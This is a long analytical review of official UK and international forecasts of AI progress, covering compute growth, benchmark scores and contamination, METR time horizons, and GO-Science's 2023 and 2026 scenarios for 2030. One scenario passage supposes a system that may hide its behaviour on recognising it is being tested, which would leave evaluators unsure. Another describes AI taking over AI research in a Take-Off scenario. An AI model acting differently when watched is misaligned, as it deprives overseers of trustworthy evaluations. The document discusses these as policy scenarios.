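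Slow adoption, the last item on GO-Science's list, would affect progress mainly by reducing investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If customers do not pay enough to justify this spending, companies may cut their investment sharply. Any further gains would then depend more on better algorithms.

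### What algorithms would add

In the interim report, Bengio's team wrote that training algorithms became ten times more efficient every two to five years in image classification, game-playing and language modelling. That is between 1.6x and 3.2x a year, close to the rates in their projection. In image classification, the compute needed to train a model to a set standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. The team saw no sign of a slowdown in language modelling, though they thought returns might soon diminish.

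Steady efficiency gains let a developer do the same thing more cheaply, but if the sceptics are right, AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, and past trends are little help in predicting one. A breakthrough might not have an immediate effect, because developers have built their hardware and software around existing methods. The 2025 report also cites evidence that some innovations have a clearer effect in large training runs than in small ones, so a researcher who tries a good idea in a small experiment may see little benefit and drop it.

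AI systems could also speed up AI research. When Bengio's team wrote the interim report, researchers were already using language models to write code, select training data and replace some human feedback. The 2026 report includes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Extrapolating past efficiency gains does not account for such an acceleration.

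### How the projections changed

Bengio's team revised their figures in each full report.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 report, January 2025 | 2026 report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, growth per year | 4x | 4x | 5x |
| Training data, growth per year | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | 1.5x to 3x | 3x | 2x to 6x |
| Largest training run by end of 2026 | 40x to 100x the largest 2023 models | About 100x the largest 2023 models | No projection |
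| Efficiency gain by end of 2026 | 3x to 20x | About 27x | No projection |
| Largest training run by 2030 | No projection | 10,000x the largest 2023 models | 125x (key points) or about 3,000x (main text) the largest models at the time of writing |

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (May 2024) and the International AI Safety Report (January 2025) both estimated that compute was growing 4x a year. The interim report projected a range for 2026, while the later report gave only the figure at the top of that range. The later report also gave a single projection for efficiency, higher than the interim report's maximum. Together, its projections imply 2,700 times the effective compute of 2023, compared with 120 to 2,000 times in the interim report. It described the efficiency rate as having "higher uncertainty", but a minister who read only the projections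 would have come away more confident in 2025 than in 2024, with little new evidence to justify it.

The 2026 report again gives a range for efficiency gains, from 2x to 6x a year. Over five years, the low end would give a 32-fold improvement and the high end almost 7,800-fold.

Its two compute figures for 2030 are harder to reconcile. At 5x a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five, so the key points may count from a later start or assume that growth slows. If a training run costs $500 million now, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year (the rate in the 2025 report), a run 125 times larger would cost about $14 billion in 2030, and one 3,000 times larger about $335 billion. By comparison, OpenAI announced a plan to spend $500 billion on all its computing infrastructure. The larger run may be physically possible, but a company would have to expect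 extraordinary profits to pay for it.

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI, whose data underlie the compute trends in all three reports. Epoch is an obvious source because it has collected this information for years, and one of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, helped draft the interim report. Because the reports share this source, the similar growth rates in the table do not independently confirm one another, and any error in Epoch's estimates of undisclosed training runs would affect every edition.

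### Checking the projection for 2026

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much. At 4x a year, training compute would also grow about 25-fold over those 28 months, so Grok 4 was almost exactly on the trend.

In the main text of the 2025 report, Bengio's team expressed the projection relative to GPT-4. On that baseline, 40x to 100x means a training run of between 8 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4 was below that range almost a year and a half before the projection's end date. If the largest runs continued to grow 4x a year, they would reach 40x in about November 2025 and 100x in July 2026.

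This agreement is only approximate, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute and the reports warn that estimates for such models may be wrong by a factor of five. GPT-4 could have used anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make Grok 4 between 5 and 125 times larger, even if the estimate for Grok 4 is exactly right. In the 2026 report, Bengio's team said more cautiously that the largest runs had "likely exceeded" 10²⁶ FLOP.

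The 2026 report uses evidence from before December 2025, so it has no estimate for the closed models of 2026, whose weights the public cannot download. Developers often keep secret the details needed for such estimates. In 2023, for example, the largest model with a publicly reported compute figure was Inflection-2, at 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the estimate for GPT-4. The published estimates therefore support the trend up to the middle of 2025, but they do not show whether the largest training run of 2026 falls inside the projected range.

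The efficiency half of the projection is even harder to check. The 2026 report's range of 2x to 6x growth a year compounds to between 8x and 216x over three years. The interim report's 3x to 20x overlaps with the bottom of that range, so we can conclude only that 3x was probably too low.

### Gains that training compute leaves out

All of these projections concern training compute. By October 2025, when Bengio's team published the first Key Update, many of the biggest improvements were coming from sources other than training compute.

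Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pre-training on a huge dataset. Post-training then strengthens particular skills. In the 2025 report, Bengio's team described a review of 16 methods for improving a model after pre-training. These methods typically needed less than 1% of the pre-training compute, but improved the model about as much as using five times the pre-training compute would have. At a growth rate of 4x a year, compute takes about fourteen months to increase fivefold. The gain is one-off, so a developer has to find another method to repeat it.

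A model can also use more compute each time it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. With more compute per question, the model can try several approaches and compare them. Returns diminish here too, since ability again rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, and the user or the company pays for the extra compute with every question.

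The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio et al.) attributed the main advances since January 2025 to these techniques, "rather than simply training larger models". It did not dismiss pre-training, noting that the four largest training runs to date had all produced models published in 2025. More thinking time helps with many problems, but the update also cited a study in which reasoning models failed on problems above a certain complexity, however much compute they had available.

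Training compute can be a misleading measure of progress. According to the 2026 report, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

Smaller developers can also catch up without a large training run by using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Some researchers have got good results with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly improve the best models, because it needs a stronger model to copy. But it can shorten the time between an ability first appearing in an expensive model and reaching a cheap one, and the second date may matter more to a government worried about misuse.

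## Test results and demonstrated abilities

Researchers test a model's abilities by giving it problems to solve or jobs to do, and all three documents used such results as evidence of how fast AI was advancing. Each score describes only one model at the time of the test, so a forecaster who turns a series of scores into a timeline has to assume that the test measures an ability people care about and that scores will keep rising at a similar rate.

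### Gaps in the models of 2023

The UK government's GO-Science paper relied more on descriptions than on scores, and it described most AI abilities at the time as partial. Models passed exams that require problem-solving but often failed at simple problems. AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by prompting itself, frequently got stuck in a loop. People claimed it had built an app, but GO-Science found such claims hard to verify.

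Paragraph 26 lists six abilities that models lacked: enhanced memory, improved planning and reasoning, improved accuracy, more autonomy, a better understanding of the physical world, and some ability to improve themselves after release. GO-Science thought it "almost certain" that models would become more capable over the next few years if developers still had the data, compute, money and skills.

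Five of the six entries are poor milestones because they describe an improvement without saying how much is needed. An official could have judged "improved planning" to be met after almost any major release since 2023. GO-Science partly recognised this problem, since it suggested finding ways to measure these abilities so that governments could watch for worrying developments.

### Rising scores

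The UK government's interim report, written by Bengio's team, relied much more on benchmarks. Its main example was MATH, a set of mathematical problems that range from primary-school questions to ones that challenge winners of international competitions. GPT-4 scored 42.5% on it, and other researchers later raised that to 84.3%, close to the score of expert human testers.

That second figure came from better ways of using the model, not from a larger model. Telling a model to work step by step, for instance, can reveal abilities that nobody saw when it was released. Bengio's team warned that initial estimates can be too low, so a test on release day may lead people to date an ability later than it actually arrived.

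The interim report also describes Anthropic's Claude 3 as approaching the performance of graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry. This was stronger evidence than most, because the questions were newer than Claude 3's initial training. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8% on MATH. The table shows how much scores changed on four of the tests in the international reports and the first Key Update.

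| Test | Problems | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics, from primary school to competition level | About 5% (2021) | 94.8% (o1, 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at PhD level | 33% (GPT-4, June 2023) | 70% (o1-preview, September 2024) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Small and medium-sized problems from real software projects | Almost 0% (start of 2024) | Over 60% (2025) |
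| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in more than 100 subjects | Under 5% (models of early 2024) | About 26% (August 2025) |

These are large gains in short periods, and the 70% on GPQA Diamond matched people with a PhD in the subject of each question. But a rise from 33% to 70% on one test doesn't represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 5% to 26% on another, and neither shows what share of the distance to AGI has been covered. Scores also can't exceed 100%. After 94.8% on MATH, even a much more capable model could gain only about five more points, so a flat line near the top of a chart doesn't show whether progress has slowed.

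### Contaminated and narrow tests

Bengio's team cautioned against reading too much into these numbers, partly because a good score may not reflect the ability the test is supposed to measure.

One reason is contamination, meaning that the test problems may be in the model's training data. GO-Science had also warned about this. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* cited an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which models reproduced up to 35% of the benchmark's text word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. It also cited a study in which rewording the questions cut reasoning models' scores by up to 65%.

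Contamination makes AI look more advanced than it is, but faulty tests can make it look less advanced. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% had test cases that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers could write correct code every time and still score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In February 2026 it said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

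Even a clean, accurate test may be too narrow. Benchmark problems usually have a clear answer and include all the necessary information, whereas an employee often has to work out what the problem is and whom to ask. The first Key Update reported that the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer-service simulation and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. AI achieved a gold-medal performance in mathematics in roughly the same period.

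The effect on people's work was also uneven. With AI tools, developers at several large companies completed 26% more tasks, but 16 experienced developers working on large codebases they knew well took 19% longer. Bengio's team attributed the difference to experience, project complexity and the quality of the tools. Benchmark progress gives early warning of when AI will take over people's jobs if workplace scores rise a year or two after benchmark scores, but it is a bad guide if they don't.

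### Abilities that appear with scale

The second objection is that some abilities seem to appear without warning. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers use more compute, but larger models may have a particular skill that small ones lack, although nobody designed them to have it. Researchers call such abilities emergent. One example in the interim report is adding large numbers accurately when told to work step by step.

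Critics reply that the jump may come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and each digit has the same independent chance of being right. At 50% per digit, the whole answer is right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% it is right about 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Researchers who mark only complete answers see scores near zero and then a sudden leap, but they would see steady improvement if they counted correct digits. Bengio's team cited research that found this pattern for some supposedly emergent abilities.

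GO-Science reported in 2023 that some experts thought early experiments could explain emergent abilities as a mixture of following instructions and matching patterns from the training data. On this view, the larger model has not acquired a separate new skill.

How much warning forecasters can expect depends on why abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. If abilities really do appear only at a certain size, tests of smaller models cannot show when the next one will arrive, and a government may learn of a dangerous ability only after someone has trained a model that has it. If the jump comes from how the tests are scored, researchers can measure partial success and extrapolate from it. If models are mostly following instructions and matching patterns, forecasters need to predict how well they will do that on unfamiliar problems.

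The critics' argument convincingly explains some sudden jumps, but it doesn't remove the practical difficulty. A bank has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so the useful ability still arrives suddenly even when the underlying one grows smoothly. Forecasters would also have to choose the right partial measure before the ability appears. Bengio's team reported that researchers had made some progress in predicting emergent abilities by January 2025, and that part of the dispute was over the definition of "emergent". Some researchers use the term only for abilities that appear suddenly or unpredictably, while others use it for any ability that comes with scale and that nobody designed.

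### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, fifteen days after the cut-off for the 2025 report, OpenAI announced early results for o3, which, like o1, uses extra compute on each problem. Bengio's note at the front of the report includes a chart of scores on four tests: advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), a mathematics competition for elite students (AIME), software engineering (SWE-bench) and abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI). He wrote that o3 was significantly stronger than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests, and that it outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of them.

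The result he called a breakthrough was on ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few small grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new one. François Chollet, who designed the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model that spring, had scored about 5%.

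Bengio thought progress might accelerate because giving models more compute per problem might overcome earlier limitations. He acknowledged that this was expensive, but cited R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were reducing the cost. He also noted that there was no public information about how o3 performed on open-ended work, and no evidence to confirm or rule out major new risks. He advised readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since his team assessed the risks.

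This was a fair reading of the results. The ARC-AGI scores supported his point about compute, and he did not treat success on puzzles as success at a job. The writers left their text unchanged and added footnotes to the passages that o3 affected, including their statement that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. That statement still held because almost no result could have contradicted it. *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* (Jackson, 2025) opened with the note.

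The report's description of the best models was out of date before publication, but its explanations of contamination and emergence are still useful in 2026. A yearly report can therefore explain the evidence well, though it is a poor source on what the newest model can do.

The tests have also become outdated quickly. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In March the foundation had released a much harder third version, on which the best model scored about 0.5%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this version with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation published both figures on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A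 trend line through such scores depends on which figure is used.

### The Key Updates

Bengio introduced the Key Updates on the grounds that significant changes in AI can come within months and sometimes weeks. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* makes the same point in its title.

The first update, in October 2025, added the Humanity's Last Exam results and the later SWE-bench Verified results in the table above. It also reported that several models reached the gold-medal standard on the problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six under competition-like conditions. The Humanity's Last Exam results need to be interpreted with care, because FutureHouse, a research organisation cited in the update, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

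The update reported that scientists used AI as an assistant to review literature, design experiments and write laboratory protocols. One system that tried to do research by itself produced papers with shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and occasional invented results.

In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, on safeguards, Bengio's team reported that at least 12 companies had published plans for testing and managing the risks of more capable models, more than twice as many as before 2025. Officials can use this count as some indication of how companies are preparing, but not to estimate when AI will gain any particular ability.

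The updates shortened the wait for new evidence, but the first appeared almost nine months after the 2025 report, so a development as significant as o3 could still go unreported for most of a year.

### Time horizons

One measure in the first update is closer to a timeline than a benchmark score is, because its unit is time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sets software engineering and reasoning tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The update reported that this 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year.

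A model's time horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, or mean that the model can be trusted with any task of that length. If the risk of failure is the same for each minute of a task, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% will succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 39 minutes. This fits with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio's team wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

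In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", or two working days. Under the same assumption about failure, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours and 99% on tasks of about 14 minutes.

Time horizons can be used to forecast when models will reach a given level. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a little over ten times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, or 3.4 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Starting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, models would reach a month-long horizon in early 2027 at the faster rate and early 2028 at the slower one. This forecast includes a level, a date and a success rate, more than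 most estimates in the official documents do. However, the success rate is not the probability that the forecast will come true, which anyone using the forecast would have to estimate separately.

The choice of trend affects the forecast more than measurement errors do. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. At the faster rate, this correction would delay the forecast by about a month, while switching to the slower rate would delay it by a year.

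METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long. Nobody can tell from the May figure whether Mythos Preview's true horizon was 16 hours or far more, or whether growth has since slowed. The tasks are also mostly about software. Bengio's team thought similar trends might hold for self-driving and for using a computer by sight, but said AI performed worse there and the evidence was weaker. A month-long horizon in programming would be an important milestone but not AGI, since nobody has shown that the same model could run a hospital ward or train a new employee.

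### The "not capable" list in late 2026

The interim report also lists three things that most experts agreed AI could not do in May 2024: perform useful robotic tasks such as housework, reliably avoid false statements, and develop entirely novel complex ideas. The 2025 report keeps the first two almost unchanged and replaces the third with independently carrying out long projects, such as programming or research that takes several days.

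**Household robotics.** In 2024, general-purpose models could plan a robot's movements but were poor at controlling them, partly because training data had to come from physical robots, which are slow and expensive to run. By January 2025, researchers were working around this by training on videos of people. The 2026 report lists several general-purpose robotics models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, but its summary still names reasoning about physical space as a weakness. The evidence up to the end of 2025 gives no good reason to remove this item. Whether it still holds in late 2026 depends on how newer robots perform in ordinary homes, which laboratory demonstrations cannot establish.

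**False statements.** This item still stands, although models have improved. According to AAP's press release for the 2026 report, hallucinations, which are false statements that language models present confidently, had become less common. In the report itself, Bengio's team wrote that developers could reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and warned that the results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. The word "reliably" sets a high standard, and a model that makes one false statement in a thousand may still not meet it in a hospital.

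**Novel ideas.** This item is now the most outdated. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that the manuscripts include a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Mathematicians have had only days to examine them, and a computer can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the idea is new or important. If even a few of the major results hold up, it will be hard to argue that AI cannot develop new, complex ideas in mathematics.

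The case is weaker in other fields. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported the same month, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

METR's 16-hour result covers programming tasks that would take a person two days, so the 2025 wording on long projects no longer holds for every such task. It is less clear whether AI systems can do this work "independently", the term used in that wording. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) said the company had built an "automated research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security,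 September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, but they suggest that in mid-2026 agents could do the programming for a research project more reliably than they could reach a sound conclusion.

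## Scenarios for 2030

Surveys of experts ask when AI will reach a given level of ability. For its scenarios, GO-Science instead fixed the year at 2030 and described several levels of ability that AI might have by then. It did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has written two sets of scenarios for 2030. It printed short versions of the first five scenarios in its October 2023 paper and promised a fuller account "shortly". That account, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024, but GO-Science did not publish it until April 2025, almost eighteen months after the Bletchley summit. It published the second set in June 2026, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

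### How GO-Science built the scenarios

GO-Science began with 27 open questions about the future of AI, such as how far models could improve themselves. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict: how capable AI will be, who will own and have access to it, how safe it will be, how much people will use it, and how well countries will cooperate. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government took part in workshops or reviewed drafts.

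For each of the five uncertainties, GO-Science described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The lower outcome for capability was gradual improvement in generative AI, with systems that answer requests under human oversight. The higher outcome was an "Initial AGI" that acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself. GO-Science admitted that using only two outcomes per uncertainty was "unrealistically binary", but this kept the number of combinations to a manageable 32.

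To reduce the 32 combinations, GO-Science used general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many parts that can't be measured. Analysts list the possible values of each part and compare them two at a time. If two values don't make sense together, they discard every combination that contains both. The table below applies this comparison to safety and use, using the experts' reasons for which outcomes belong together.

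| | Lower use | Higher use |
|---|---|---|
| More safe | Possible, for example if the products are not very useful | Fits well, because people are more likely to use systems they consider safe |
| Less safe | Fits well, because people and businesses are unlikely to trust the systems | Fits badly, because people would have to rely on systems they distrust |

Ruling out the bottom-right cell removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can still combine in eight ways. Five uncertainties make ten pairs with four cells each, so the exercise takes 40 such judgements. GO-Science was left with 13 internally consistent futures. Experts then voted to help pick five that were sufficiently "diverse and interesting", though not necessarily likely.

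The analysis depends on what experts find believable at the time. None of the 2023 scenarios combines low safety with high use, but one of the 2026 scenarios, Take-Off, does. In it, countries in an arms race hand critical systems to an AI that some people have already warned about. The experts in 2023 based their reasoning on trust, but competition can push organisations to use systems they don't trust.

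### From "AI disappoints" to a claimed AGI

In the fuller report, GO-Science scored the capability in each scenario from 1 to 5.

| 2023 scenario | Score | What AI can do by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 1 | Writes better text than in 2023, but makes factual errors, struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Produces video, voices and text that people can hardly tell from human work |
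| AI disrupts the workforce | 4 | Does specific jobs very well with less supervision, and controls robots and vehicles |
| Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | Plans and carries out complex tasks as an autonomous agent, learning new skills on the way |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | 5 | Seems able to do almost any cognitive task without specific training |

Two scenarios share the top score. In "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers make a breakthrough in the late 2020s by combining several AI systems into agents that anyone can use. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a big technology company develops its system using new model designs and more compute and data, and keeps the details secret. As 2030 nears, it claims to have built AGI.

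In one GO-Science scenario, a company claims to have built "AGI", which GO-Science keeps in inverted commas, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system has almost all the abilities that GO-Science listed as missing from 2023 models, perhaps even self-improvement. That list had no dates, so the scenario adds 2030 as a possible one. Evaluators cannot tell whether the system is behaving normally or hiding something because it has recognised the test.

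At the other end, "AI disappoints" still includes some progress. A few organisations use semi-autonomous agents by 2030, but investors lose patience and move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. All five scenarios include some improvement in frontier models, in varying amounts, because GO-Science treated it as close to certain.

### What GO-Science left out on purpose

GO-Science wrote that its scenarios were not predictions. It used "plausible" to mean that the experts generally felt the events could happen. It gave none of the 2023 scenarios a probability, and in 2026 it said that estimating likelihoods was outside the scope of its work. It did make one rough judgement of likelihood in the fuller report, describing some more radical outcomes as "wildcards" that were possible but not likely by 2030.

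The scenarios also leave out new UK government action. This is sensible for a planning exercise, because an official testing a proposed law needs to see what the world would look like without it. But GO-Science called it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030 in the fuller report, so it didn't expect any of the five scenarios to happen as written.

The 2023 scenarios exclude futures that go mostly well. Most of the experts thought governments would have to act to deal with the risks, so a benign future without new policy would have been hard to justify. Even the "AI disappoints" scenario includes stagnant productivity and harm from inaccurate systems. GO-Science deliberately chose difficult futures, so the number of bad outcomes in the set is not evidence of how AI will turn out.

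GO-Science relaxed this rule in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In the new scenario Augmented Growth, the economy booms and AI systems mostly behave as intended. They do so partly because allies, including the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, have agreed safety standards. The UK is a member, so the scenario presumably includes some action by its government.

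### The 2026 scenarios

GO-Science worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and DSIT on the new set. They kept the method but made AI's effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. They also moved limits on compute and data into the capability uncertainty, because these limits affect capability directly.

In Annex A, GO-Science described three trajectories for capability. The five scenarios share them, as the table shows.

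| 2026 scenario | Pace of progress | What AI can do by 2030 | Capability score | Closest 2023 scenario and its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | 1 | AI disappoints, 1 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | The same | 1 | AI "Wild West", 3 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | 3 | None |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | The same, from 2029 | 3 | AI disrupts the workforce, 4 |
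| Take-Off | Accelerates | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | 5 | Advanced AI on a knife edge, 5, with parts of Unpredictable advanced AI, 5 |

The trajectories make different assumptions about the inputs to AI. In Slow Burn, progress slows because developers run short of compute and of good data for specialised work, and current model designs reach their limits. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In the middle trajectory, larger training runs, better algorithms and better software around the models keep progress going. In Take-Off, progress accelerates because AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems helps build the next one faster.

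Only one of GO-Science's 2023 scenarios included a system that its developer called AGI. In the 2026 scenarios, AGI exists by 2030 in three of the five, if "human-level" in GO-Science's definition of AGI means the level of an average person. GO-Science did not draw attention to this change. As in 2023, it advised policymakers not to focus too much on AGI. It thought AGI could come before 2030 if developers can scale up current techniques quickly enough, or significantly later if those techniques have fundamental limits.

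Annex C compares the new scenarios with the old ones. GO-Science gives three different dates for the old report: April 2024 on the contents page of the PDF edition, April 2025 in the web edition and January 2024 in the heading of the comparison table. According to the annex, GO-Science lowered the capability score from 3 in "AI 'Wild West'" to 1 in Open Frontier. The score in Transformation Economy is also lower than in its 2023 counterpart, though the annex does not mention this change.

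GO-Science changed what the scores mean between 2023 and 2026, so an official who read only Annex C could wrongly conclude that it had become less optimistic about progress. In 2023 the top of the scale was an initial AGI, and in 2026 it was AI that outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. The bottom of the scale moved up too. Open Frontier has a lower score than "AI 'Wild West'", but its AI is far more capable. It writes nearly all code and can automate cyberattacks that last for weeks.

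GO-Science also changed its view of AI's social effects. One of its 2023 wildcards was that people would become less sociable because AI could meet their social needs. By 2026, Slow Burn, the mildest of the new scenarios, included a version of this, with many young people depending on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance.

### How far the slowest scenario rose

GO-Science replaced its slowest scenario, "AI disappoints", with Slow Burn, which assumes considerably more capable AI. Both scenarios score 1 for capability, but a score of 1 in 2026 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". GO-Science wrote in Annex C that AI was now unlikely to "conclusively disappoint".

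The slowdown also starts later in "Slow Burn" than in "AI disappoints", where developers never get far beyond the models of 2023. In "Slow Burn", AI improves for about two more years, and progress slows only after 2028. By 2030, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity and can do the work of a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks. It still occasionally needs people to step in, and skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work.

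GO-Science did not quantify the increase, but the length of software tasks that AI can complete gives a rough idea. It cited METR's finding that the 50% time horizon of leading models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Under "AI disappoints", models would have stayed not far above 4 minutes. In the slow trajectory of 2026, AI completes software tasks that would take an experienced person "days". If that means three working days, or 24 hours, the floor rose roughly 360-fold. This applies only to software and similar fields, and GO-Science did not state a success rate.

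Most of that increase had already happened when GO-Science published the new scenarios. A month earlier, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least two working days for Claude Mythos Preview. The slow trajectory still requires better reliability and some ability to learn on the job, but its minimum for software capability in 2030 mainly corrected for progress that GO-Science had missed in 2023.

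The middle trajectory looks cautious for the same reason. GO-Science describes it as a continuation of current trends, with AI completing tasks that take a person "a month or longer" by 2030. In its annex, GO-Science reports that task length doubles about every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to a full working month by mid-2028 and seven or eight months of work by the start of 2030. The figures GO-Science cites for 2024 to 2026 imply a faster doubling time of about three months. GO-Science warns that METR's data do not directly measure messier kinds of work, which is a good reason for caution about most jobs but a weaker one for programming.

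### The four trajectories in the 2026 report

Bengio's team also looked ahead to 2030 in the 2026 report, describing four trajectories in which progress plateaus, slows, continues steadily or accelerates. These probably come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), which Hamish Hobbs and colleagues wrote for the OECD, a member of the report's expert panel. GO-Science lists the same paper among its references, and Hobbs was one of the outside experts who advised on or reviewed its 2026 scenarios. The similarity between the report's trajectories and GO-Science's is therefore weak evidence that either set is right.

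The main difference is that GO-Science has trajectories for slower, continued and faster progress, but none for a plateau. It argued that even after a sharp slowdown, companies could get more out of AI by finding new ways to build it into products. That may well be true, but models also improve in the Slow Burn scenario.

METR's later results already rule out a plateau at the level of early 2026, but progress could still stop in 2027. A department that tests its plans only against GO-Science's scenarios would not consider a stop in 2027. That possibility matters most for plans that count on savings from better AI, and GO-Science itself found that AI should become the main source of UK productivity growth.

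### Planning without a date

Scenarios let a department test a plan without first settling when AGI will arrive. For example, AI-enabled cyberattacks are a problem to some degree in all five of the 2026 scenarios, so a plan to protect public services against cyberattacks is worth having whichever scenario turns out to be closest to the truth. Officials whose AGI forecasts differ by thirty years could still agree to fund it.

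An accurate forecast of AI capability would also leave out much of what a department needs to know, such as how much unemployment to budget for. AI has the same abilities in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but unemployment stays stable in the first, where companies use AI mainly to help their workers, and reaches the level of a recession in the second, where they use it to replace workers.

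Scenarios are less useful when a plan works in some futures and wastes money in others. Suppose that retraining office workers costs £100 million, saves £400 million in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and saves nothing in the other three scenarios. If all five are equally likely, the chance of a benefit is 40%, the expected saving is £160 million and the plan is worthwhile. If those two scenarios have a combined chance of only 10%, the expected saving is £40 million, which is less than the plan costs. The plan is worthwhile only if their combined chance is above 25%, and GO-Science does not estimate that chance.

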